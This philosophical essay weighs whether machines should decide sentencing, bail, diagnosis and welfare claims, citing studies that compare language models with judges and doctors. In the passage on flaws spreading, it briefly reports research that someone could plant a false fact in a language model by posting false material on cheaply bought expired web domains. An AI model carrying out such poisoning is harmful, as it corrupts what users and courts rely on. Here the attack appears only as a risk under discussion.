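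Competence can be judged by the record of past decisions and the justifications offered for them. Under clear standards, the record matters most. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how, and if he keeps losing, good explanations do little to show that he is competent. Under fuzzy standards there is no such record, so the justifications matter more. For example, a colleague can assess a professor's grading by reading her reasons for each grade, but not by counting how many grades are "correct".

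Moor's example of a machine that could give reasons was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It applied more than 200 rules, and a doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Moor used the same approach against Weizenbaum's claim that computers are outsiders whose decisions rest on bases nobody should accept. A visiting doctor may treat an infection better than anyone in the community, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing the drug. Moor added that Weizenbaum never made clear whether "bases" meant the machine's inner workings or the reasons it could give. If Weizenbaum meant the reasons, people can read and judge them. This is a good answer when the patient's recovery will also show who was right.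 Sentencing has no such check, so there the answer depends on how much we can learn from a decider's stated reasons, and experiments on judges suggest that we learn less than Moor hoped.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study. William Grove and colleagues collected 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies. More experience did not close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when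 they had also interviewed the person.

One reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while a person's weighting shifts from one case to the next. Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. If it predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the prediction because the formula can't take the injury into account. However, experts think they have found such exceptions much more often than they actually have.

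Formulas generally do well, but a particular product on sale may not. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They also asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of real defendants. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the recruits' pooled answers were right 67% of the time. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as either.

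Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that the volunteers had succeeded partly because Dressel and Farid told them after each answer whether it was correct. Without that feedback, the algorithms did better than the people. A judge setting bail rarely gets such feedback.

### The defendants nobody released

A bail decision can be checked against whether the defendant turns up for trial, but only if the judge released him. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is a serious problem for comparing judges with a program, because judges may have had good reasons for jailing people that are missing from the data. Suppose a judge jails everyone who threatens a witness in the courtroom, the files do not mention the threats, and released defendants with similar files behave well. A program trained on those files would predict that the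 defendants who made threats are safe to release.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of about 750,000 New York City defendants. It relied on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and judges are assigned cases largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can have the program choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in the comparison was actually released, so the court knows how each of them behaved.

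"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that a program deciding which defendants to jail before trial could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program ranked as riskiest.

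The comparison of strict and lenient judges cannot show what would have happened to people whom even lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The estimates also leave out anything else a judge might properly care about, such as whether a jailed defendant would lose her job or her children would lose their home. Still, this is much better evidence than a score on a list of invented cases, because it compares the program with judges deciding real cases.

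### Language models and judges

Recent experiments in which language models decide whole cases build on earlier work with human judges, some of which reflects poorly on the judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges an invented appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether he was a sympathetic figure. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

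In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated this experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared it with the 31 original judges. The model followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy, the opposite of what the judges had done. Law students who took part had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but none worked.

In another experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law should apply to a car accident. Some judges sat in an imaginary court with a clear rule for making that choice, and others in one with a looser standard. Klerman and Spamann report that about 77% followed the law under the rule and fewer than half under the standard. Sympathy made no difference this time, so the result of the war crimes experiment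 may not hold for judging in general. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said that language models given a problem of this kind applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

Whether that makes them better judges depends on what counts as a mistake. Lawmakers often choose a loose standard so that judges can adapt the result to the case, so some departures from the expected answer are what the standard was meant to allow. Others are errors, and the experiment doesn't show which are which. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. Most people would not, but the reason may be students' general lack of experience rather than their respect for precedent. Posner and Saran concluded that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements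 about what judges should do.

The difference between the models and people goes beyond these two cases. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with lay people, lawyers and judges across about 50,000 decisions in which a rule conflicted with fairness. People balanced the two, while the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or showing precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models.

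These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are not all so rigid. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark, classifies each answer by whether it comes closest to a sound decision, a rigid application of the rule or discretion with no basis in law. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest to the sound decision 91% of the time and to the rigid one 5% of the time. Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, came closest to the sound decision only 34% of the time, and its most common fault was ungrounded discretion, at 45%. It would therefore be unwise to object to machine judges in general for being too rigid. But *JusticeAxis* can score answers only because the sound decision in each case was settled beforehand, and in a real court the parties disagree about which decision is sound.

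Sentencing has the same difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The study concluded that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

Suppose five judges give the same man 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years, and a program gives him the average, 5. If 5 years is the right sentence, the program makes no error and the judges are wrong by 1.2 years on average. If the right sentence is 8 years, the program is three years too lenient every time. The judges are also wrong by three years on average, but two of them come closer than the program. Whatever the right sentence is, the program's error is never larger than the judges' average error, but the same would be true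 of a fixed sentence of 5 years set without looking at the case.

### Stated reasons

Posner doubts that AI will replace judges, first because it cannot reliably explain its decisions. A model writes plausible legal arguments, he said, but it is not clear that those arguments produced the decision. This worry is fair, but if it disqualifies a machine, it also disqualifies many judges, because Spamann and Klöhn found the same problem in people. Their judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character, the only factor that had measurably affected their decisions.

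A machine's reasons can also look better than they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They got 72% of the facts right on average, but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. One examiner said the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Moor's second kind of evidence is therefore useful only if someone competent has time to read it carefully, and a court with a backlog is trying to save that time.

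### Language models and doctors

Doctors usually find out eventually what was wrong with a patient, so diagnosis has clearer standards than sentencing. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's model o1 with two experienced doctors on 76 real emergency cases at a Boston hospital. Two other doctors graded the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever guess. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

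| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was greatest at triage, when there was least information. In a separate test on five written cases about what to do next for a patient, an early version of o1 scored a median of 89%, against 34% for doctors with their usual reference materials. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. The December 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but *Science* published the study under a title without the word "superhuman".

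The comparison covered text only. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that such studies make doctors compete on the machine's "home turf", by having them read a summary that another clinician wrote after seeing the patient. A doctor at the bedside can see that someone is grey and sweating. The objection holds against replacing doctors, because somebody still has to examine the patient and write the notes. It is weaker against using the model for a second opinion, since a colleague consulted by telephone has no more information than the model. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often have to decide whom to treat first and where to send them, which is a different task from diagnosis.

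The fair human comparison also depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) found that models did much better than individual doctors on very difficult published cases, but questioned whether a single doctor was the right comparison. A hospital would send such a patient to specialists, so a fair test there would compare the model with the hospital's whole team. In a village with no doctor, a fair test would compare the model with no diagnosis at all.

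Results in this field go out of date quickly. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* reports a review of 83 studies in which older models were right 52.1% of the time and expert doctors did 15.8% better. Anyone who had refused a machine because of those results would have had to reconsider within a few years. But progress is uneven. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models were consistently weakest at listing the possible diagnoses, the task on which o1 had beaten the Boston doctors.

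Treatment decisions often have no single right answer, and models disagree about them as doctors do. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models four such decisions, five times each. One concerned a woman with a high risk of stroke who had just been treated for a bleeding ulcer. Three models usually recommended restarting her blood thinner before she went home, and the other three usually did not. Some models changed their answer in two runs out of five. None mentioned that the question was open, which a doctor relying on the answer would most need to know.

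### The case for the machine

The people who now decide are inconsistent, slow and expensive, and this harms people. When two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one gets three years and the other seven, at least one of them has suffered an injustice, even if both judges were conscientious. Usually neither offender finds out. A court can test a program by changing one fact of a case at a time, but a judge given the same test would remember the case.

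Delay also harms people. Defendants wait in jail for hearings, and patients stay ill while they wait for appointments. Posner pointed to an AI arbitration system from the American Arbitration Association that is meant to settle disputes faster and far more cheaply. Someone who is owed a few hundred dollars and cannot afford a lawyer may get no decision at all unless a machine makes it.

The strongest consideration is the harm done by refusing to use the machine. If the Boston figures held in ordinary practice, then among every 1,000 patients arriving at such a hospital, the model would correctly diagnose roughly 120 to 170 more at triage than one of those doctors would. A hospital that turned the model down would be responsible for some of the missed diagnoses, just as it would be if it refused to buy a better scanner. People tend to overlook this harm because nobody can identify the patients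 an unused machine would have helped, whereas the victims of a machine's mistake are known. Anyone who wants to keep a human decider, knowing that more patients will die as a result, has to say what justifies those deaths.

However, consistent judgements can be unfair. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found models more consistent than people but still biased, particularly against white defendants. Consistency can also hide how much people disagree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts use to decide, for example, whether someone was careless. The models' answers were usually in line with people's but varied much less. If a third of the public thinks a driver behaved reasonably, a jury of twelve will probably include someone who says so, but twelve copies of one model may not.

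A flaw in a program also spreads further than a flaw in a person, because a program that is too harsh affects every court that uses it, while a harsh judge affects only one courtroom. Harvard Law School's *can chatgpt replace judges* cites a speaker's account of research showing that someone could plant a false fact in a language model by spending $60 on expired web domains and posting false material on them. Bribing every judge in a country would cost much more. However, a technician who finds a program's flaw can correct it everywhere at once, and there is no known way to correct judges like this.

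### Three dubious maxims

People who accept some machine decision-making often look for a simple rule to limit it. Moor considered three, which he called "dubious maxims", and gave a counterexample to each.

One possible rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy making their own choices, and a computer that competently decided which shoe you should put on first would only make your life worse. But Moor thought there was a powerful moral argument for letting a computer decide if its diagnoses and suggested treatments would save many lives, however much doctors enjoyed the work. The example proves less than he claimed, because a computer that suggests a treatment is giving advice, which the patient can still refuse. It does show that a doctor's wish to go on making diagnoses is not a good enough reason to accept worse ones.

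Moor offered two counterexamples to the maxim *Computers should never make any decisions that humans can make more competently*. Factory work and long space journeys may be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept a slightly worse decider and spare people the job. This seems right when the people spared the job are also the ones who suffer from the mistakes, or when the mistakes do little harm. It is less persuasive for a welfare office, where a machine would spare the clerk the boredom of checking claims but the claimants would bear the extra errors.

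Moor found the maxim *Computers should never make any decisions that humans cannot override* the most reasonable of the three, but attributed some of its appeal to science fiction. If computers drove cars much more safely than people, he argued, and the accident rate soared whenever people took over, there would be a persuasive case for not letting them take over. His example is an argument against a passenger's power to seize the wheel, but not against a government's power to take the whole fleet off the road if its record turns out to be worse than expected. The evidence that overriding the computer is dangerous could also change with the next version of the software, so somebody must be able to act on new evidence.

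Moor concluded that we should treat computer decision-making as a tool and ask in each situation whether it would serve our values better. He permanently ruled out only computer decisions about our basic goals and the priorities among them. Johnson (2025) replied in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that this separation is impossible to maintain because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make.

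### A million benefit claims

Suppose a welfare agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 10,000, or 1%, are cheating. It buys a model that catches 95% of the cheats and clears 95% of the honest claimants. The model flags 9,500 cheats, but it also flags 5% of the 990,000 honest claimants, which is 49,500 people. Only 16% of the 59,000 people flagged are cheating, even though the model is right about 95% of each group, because honest claimants outnumber cheats by 99 to 1.

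The agency can set the model to flag people only on stronger evidence. Suppose the model then catches 70% of the cheats and clears 99% of the honest claimants.

| | First setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 9,500 | 7,000 |
| Cheats missed | 500 | 3,000 |
| Honest people flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| All people flagged | 59,000 | 16,900 |
| Share of flagged people who cheat | 16% | 41% |
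| Share of all claimants classified correctly | 95.0% | 98.7% |

The stricter setting spares 39,600 honest people and misses 2,500 more cheats, which is about 16 people spared for each extra cheat missed. So an agency should prefer the first setting only if it thinks missing one cheat is at least about 16 times as bad as wrongly flagging one honest person. It might think so if a flag only leads to a letter asking for a payslip, but hardly if a flag stops the payments, as has happened in real benefit systems.

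Overall accuracy, in the last row of the table, can't settle this choice. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% of claimants correctly, which is better than either setting. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so by that measure it isn't worth accusing 9,900 honest people to catch 7,000 cheats. Flagging nobody stops being the best policy once a missed cheat counts as more than 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Testing can't determine what that ratio should be, so somebody has to choose it. If the agency simply accepts the supplier's default setting, it leaves the choice to the supplier's engineers.

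The agency also needs the same two figures for its own staff. Suppose its caseworkers catch 60% of the cheats and clear 97% of the honest claimants. The stricter setting is better on both figures, so it makes fewer mistakes of each kind whatever the ratio. The first setting catches far more cheats than the caseworkers but wrongly flags 19,800 more people, so whether it is better than them again depends on the ratio.

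Finding these figures takes some effort. If the agency investigates only the people somebody has flagged, it never learns how many cheats everyone missed, just as a court never learns what the people it jailed would have done if released. But the agency can also investigate a few thousand claims chosen at random, including those that look honest. A court would find a similar experiment much harder to justify.

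## Whether it matters that a person decides

Some people think there would be nothing to object to if a program made no more mistakes than the best person available for the job. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a legal version of Turing's test, which the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas describes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A panel of expert lawyers reads judgments by a machine and by human judges, and the machine passes if its judgments persuade the panel at least as well as the judges' do. Volokh held that only the result matters, and that if a machine passed, nothing but an irrational attachment to human judges would keep us from using it.

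His test gives the equal-accuracy assumption some meaning under fuzzy standards, where nobody can count the errors. But the assumption doesn't remove the machine's other advantages. Tasioulas reports a backlog of 30 million court cases in India and 80 million in Brazil. At equal accuracy, insisting on human judges makes many people in these cases wait longer, so a human judge has to add something that justifies the delay.

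The assumption excludes some popular stories about machines. The American data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) rightly calls the story plainly troubling. But Taylor's complaint is that the check was wrong, and she would have had the same complaint against a careless clerk.

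### Correct decisions on bad grounds

Weizenbaum objected that computers always decide on bases nobody should accept, and he meant this to apply even when their decisions are correct. Moor answered that an informed outsider can be competent. He also expected that any computer better than people at some decision would very likely make it in a different way, so a difference in method cannot by itself count against the machine.

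Moor wins this exchange on competence. But he conceded that there may be good reasons not to give outsiders the *power* to decide. A Canadian who knows French law perfectly still cannot sentence anyone in Paris. She lacks only an appointment, which France could give her. Anyone who thinks a machine should never get such an appointment has to name something that judging requires and an appointment cannot supply.

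Weizenbaum's claim is easier to defend if we narrow it to say that some grounds are unacceptable because they are not reasons for the decision at all. Tasioulas gives the example of Lex Machina, which predicts the outcome of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do. It uses data on more than 100,000 past cases, including the names of the judges and the law firms. Suppose its predictions always matched the correct ruling, and a court began to issue them as rulings. A company that lost partly because of which law firm it had hired would have a fair complaint, even if it deserved to lose, because the firm's name is not a reason to rule for or against anyone, though it may be good evidence of who will win.

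This objection holds even if the machine is as accurate as a person. Another of Tasioulas's examples is an image program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. The objection to that program is instead about competence, because it will sooner or later mistake a husky in a snowy garden for a wolf.

The narrower claim applies wherever we owe someone a justification, as we do when we refuse a benefit, fail a student or rule against a litigant. It does not apply to finding a tumour, because we don't owe the patient a justification for the tumour. It is also weaker than Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily", since it would not rule out a program that reached its ruling from the statute and the facts of the case. It would also count against some human judges. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment were swayed by whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure, which, like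 the name of a law firm, is not a legal reason for a ruling.

### Acting for the right reasons

A stricter version of the demand would exclude even the program that works from the statute. In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser published *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, which concerned weapons. In a passage that Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, quotes, they wrote that moral judgement requires at least one of four things:

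- the ability to reach wide reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together;
- the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations;
- moral imagination;
- the ability to have moral experiences that feel a certain way.

They held that robots cannot have these abilities even in principle. This becomes an objection to machine judges only if we add that whoever makes a grave decision about a person should make it for the reasons that justify it. Suppose a judge gives a burglar the sentence he deserves, but only because she despises his accent. He has a complaint against her even though the sentence is right. If a machine has no moral judgement, it can also give him the sentence he deserves, but never *because* he deserves it.

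But the two cases differ, because the judge acted out of contempt and the machine has no motive. A parking meter charges the right fee for no reason of its own, and nobody feels wronged. So the objection has to show that the absence of good reasons is itself a wrong. This is plausible when the decider's attitude is part of what the person receives, as with an apology or forgiveness. An apology from someone who feels no regret is hardly an apology. Punishment is partly like this, because it condemns the offender as well as locking him up, but setting a credit limit is not.

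A supporter of machine judges could also say that the right reasons are present, since legislators had them when they wrote the law that the machine applies. But the legislators never considered this burglar, which would not matter much if the law fixed his sentence completely. If it left a range of two to six years, somebody or something has to weigh his case to choose a sentence within that range, and the legislators' reasons do not determine that choice.

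The claim about what robots can never do looks less secure than it did in 2015. A language model can revise a principle when someone gives it a counterexample, which at least resembles the search for reflective equilibrium. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that the resemblance is superficial because the model experiences nothing. Their case would then depend mainly on the fourth ability, and they would have to explain why a judge needs to feel the force of a consideration to weigh it correctly.

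### Bearing the weight

A man who learns that he will spend his life in prison, or that his insurer will not pay for the treatment that could save him, may want more than a correct decision. Susienka thinks he is entitled to more, and that this would remain true if engineers made progress on bias, explanation and legal accountability. Her argument has four steps:

1. We owe people what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, simply because they are human moral agents.
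2. When a decision cuts to the core of someone's life, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of it. That person must appreciate what the decision means for this particular life, endorse it and communicate it.
3. A machine cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotion and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Handing such a decision to a machine therefore fails to respect the person, even if human experts agree with the result.

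Her argument covers high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. It is separate from the worry about a responsibility gap, because her complaint arises even when nothing has gone wrong.

A natural reply is that the one who decides need not be the one who recognises the defendant as a person. A machine could work out the sentence, and a kind and serious person could then sit down with the defendant, explain it and listen to him. Susienka answers that someone who reports a machine's conclusion without endorsing it has not taken up the stance of a moral agent. This is right about a manager who says "the system has turned you down" and ends the call. But suppose the person studies the file, thinks the sentence is just and is prepared to say so. If she could have refused it, she has made the decision and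 the machine has only advised her. If she could not, the defendant still gets somebody who understands his situation. He may have no chance to change the result, but it isn't obvious that he lacks respect. Susienka's argument needs the stronger claim that respect must come from whoever has the power to decide, which she supports mainly by appeal to the roles of judge and doctor.

She also argues that a machine judges a person by statistics about other people, such as those with the same postcode, and that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. The second claim is too strong, since a patient learns something useful from hearing that nine in ten people survive an operation. Her complaint has more force in sentencing, where someone might stay in prison longer because of what their neighbours did. But then we should object to such evidence whoever uses it, and judges generalise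 about people too.

The second half of Susienka's case concerns the people who hand over the decision. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's remark that in a free society, every statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Juries sometimes acquit a defendant who plainly broke the law because they think the law is unjust. A program scored on existing law would count each such acquittal as an error. Even if a program applied existing law as accurately as people do, its results might not be as good over time, because people who have to apply a harsh law to somebody in front of them may come to want it changed. Susienka also draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for how they live together.

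This part of the argument is a prediction about what happens to citizens and institutions, and it could be wrong. A published record of a million sentences imposed by machines might reveal a cruel law sooner than the scattered impressions of a few thousand judges. But somebody would have to read the record and care about it, and a public that never takes part in sentencing may do neither.

### Someone who could stand in the dock

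The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, proposed a different test for who should judge. They thought that in a democracy, those who judge should also be open to being judged. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day face a jury applying the same law to her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this *role-reversibility*. It brings the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" into the act of judging, and it makes a verdict something that citizens impose on themselves. By this test, they write, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They argue that role-reversibility explains some of the central features of juries and is among the best reasons for keeping them, though they do not claim that juries arose because of it.

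*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) describes role-reversibility as a duty-based reason to keep some kinds of judgement human, even if intelligent machines produced better results by every measure. The argument applies most clearly to criminal trials. It gives little reason to keep people reading X-rays, because a radiologist's authority does not come from the possibility that she will need an X-ray too.

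Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replied that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, we want judges to live under their own rulings partly because people with power tend to be harsher on others than on themselves. A machine with no interests of its own may not need this restraint. But the people who commission the machine do have interests, so they would need to be subject to its rulings.

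Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether role-reversibility is a safeguard or part of what self-government means. A safeguard can be replaced by a better one, but if role-reversibility is part of self-government, replacing it would be like replacing elections with an accurate forecast of how people would vote. The second view is attractive for juries but harder to hold about courts in general, because many human judges cannot change places with the people before them. For example, a judge who decides whether to deport a foreigner is usually a citizen and so cannot be deported.

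Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Tasioulas rejects the idea that mercy cannot be codified. He understands it as leniency beyond what someone deserves, out of charitable concern for their welfare, perhaps because they have repented or suffered an abusive childhood. People can state these reasons, so a machine could produce suitably merciful sentences. But he thinks the same sentence would mean something different coming from a machine, because it would not express one human being's sympathy for another.

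So a machine could not supply the attitude behind the leniency. It is hard to say how much that attitude is worth compared with the leniency itself. A prisoner released two years early by a machine would probably not exchange those years for a longer sentence from a judge who felt sorry for him. If the machine and the judge are equally accurate, he doesn't have to choose between leniency and sympathy, and it is then reasonable for him to prefer the judge.

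### The value of the procedure

Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that we care about procedures as well as outcomes. He compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. In diagnosis, getting the right answer may be all that matters, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But sentencing by a robot seems to sacrifice something, even if its sentences are less biased and more consistent than a person's. He thinks part of what is lost is the reciprocity among citizens that the rule of law involves.

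In the 2023 lecture, Tasioulas names three things that a good procedure provides. The first is an explanation that justifies the decision in terms the defendant can understand. The second is answerability, meaning that a human judge can commit herself to upholding the law and take responsibility for a particular ruling. The third is solidarity, which exists when the judge and the judged both reason about the same legal standards, the judge to apply them and the judged to foresee how officials will apply them. Tasioulas also points out that punishing someone shows him respect by treating him as responsible for what he did, which we do not do with small children or animals. He suggests that this respect can be fully expressed only by a sentencer who can take responsibility too.

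Explanation is the weakest of the three reasons for preferring people, since better machines could provide it. The other two are harder for machines to provide, but Tasioulas accepts that bad decisions can reduce or destroy their value. For example, solidarity with a judge benefits nobody if the judge ignores the law.

He also questions whether the idea of equal accuracy always makes sense. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery, yet she may have no single best career, only several that are no worse than one another. A machine that picked one of these for her would make no mistake, but it would still take something from her, because people form their own tastes and characters by choosing among good options. This is a strong argument against letting a program run a person's life, however well it chooses.

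This argument is less persuasive when the choice affects somebody else. Tasioulas suggests that some of the variation among judges falls within the range of acceptable answers. But the judge has the freedom to choose within that range, while the defendant bears the consequences. The variation can also be too wide to defend. *Noise*, a book on inconsistent judgement by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports that one American judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another 88%. Unless their cases were very different, at least one of them was far outside any acceptable range. Tasioulas agrees that consistency has to be balanced against the value of human choice, and that neither always outweighs the other.

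Tasioulas says a right to a human decision could impose any of three duties: to let people opt out of an automated decision, to let them appeal it to a person, or to keep machines out altogether. The arguments so far support different duties. If the right is meant to respect the defendant, he should be able to give it up. Susienka mentions that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer a machine, and she does not want to stop them. If the right is meant to protect self-government, the defendant's consent is not enough, just as a voter may not sell her vote even if she wants to. An opt-out is also little use if the machine can decide today but no human judge is free for four years.

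Tasioulas doubts that we can settle the matter one decision at a time. He suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for human beings, with each society largely free to choose which. This would explain why handing over any one kind of decision can look harmless while handing over all of them does not. But it is little help to someone judging a single proposal, who would have to know how many other decisions machines already make.

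### Huq's doubts

Huq examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found that none of them justifies it in general:

- People might decide more accurately across the whole population.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and in offering reasons.
- A machine's way of deciding might be defective in itself, because it fails to consider people individually or to give reasoned judgments.
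- Machine decisions might have harmful effects on society as a whole, particularly on who holds power.

Huq also found the line between human and machine decisions less clear than it looks, because people design the machines. In his view, those who demand a human decision are really asking for a person to be involved at a particular time. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is usually called well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in every 100 people given a 20% risk go on to do what the score predicts. Huq's right would require more than this, because it also includes due process, privacy and equality.

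When people demand human decisions without asking why they want them, they can end up with worse decisions, as happened in Flint, Michigan. In 2018, Huq reports, the city gave in to community pressure, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes, and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The residents may well have had reasons to distrust the city, but none of the arguments from recognition, reciprocity or mercy applies to choosing which pipe to dig up.

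Huq's disagreement with Susienka and Tasioulas is narrower than his conclusion suggests. He holds that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgements, and he thinks many matters now decided at trial are unsuitable for them because there is too little data to make effective predictions. But he thinks machines could handle welfare claims, hiring, and the predictions used in bail and sentencing. The dispute is over which decisions are morally charged. If a bail decision depends only on how likely the defendant is to abscond, a calibrated score is enough. Tasioulas objects that it also depends on how serious the charge is, how strong the evidence is and what will happen to the defendant's children. He complains that those who favour algorithms for bail have altered the problem to suit the tool. Someone judging a proposal should therefore list everything the present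 decider may take into account, before anybody describes the decision as a prediction.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses Huq's view, which it sums up as a right to better decisions, whether by people or by machines. This is hard to disagree with, but it can't settle the question until we know what "better" includes. Tasioulas could accept the claim if "better" includes the value of the procedure, but if it means only fewer errors, the claim assumes that he is wrong about procedures.

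Another critic, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026), thinks the values are real but the right does not protect them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he concludes that it has failed at all its various purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He wants the law to protect human agency in other ways because he thinks a focus on keeping a person in the process is no longer enough.

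### Officials who already decide by rule

Officials now make many decisions about people's lives by applying a table, though arguments for a human decider often seem to assume a wise judge with time to think. A benefits clerk looks up the claimant's income and number of children, reads off the amount and moves on to the next file. She may never meet the claimant, and she would not be allowed to pay him more if she felt sorry for him. This restriction protects claimants whom officials dislike, because officials who follow their sympathies also follow their dislikes.

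If nobody objects to the clerk on principle, it is hard to object on principle to a machine that reads the same table. Alrawashdeh (2023), in the competition essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes *original* decisions, which create a rule or a policy, from *derivative* decisions, which carry one out. The governing body of a sport makes original decisions and the referee makes derivative ones. Alrawashdeh would reserve original decisions for people, but thinks there may be good reasons to give derivative ones to computers if a person accepts responsibility for them.

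However, she puts judges on the derivative side, because their job is to apply existing laws. By her standard, a machine could take over the decisions that Susienka most wants to keep human. She admits that the boundary is blurred and that many decisions are a mixture. In sentencing, for example, the statute sets the range and the judge chooses within it. The important factor is how much the rule leaves open, and this varies within a single office. The clerk who reads the table may also decide, with no table to consult, whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment because her mother was dying.

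A sceptic can add that even officials with discretion often don't use it well. A magistrate with forty cases to get through before lunch may give each defendant a few minutes and never look up. He does not bear the weight of his decisions in Susienka's sense, so it is unclear what the fortieth defendant would lose if a machine decided instead. Tasioulas answers the charge that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He says his argument depends on what we can intelligibly *hope* for, and that we can hope for explanation, answerability and solidarity from people but not from AI systems.

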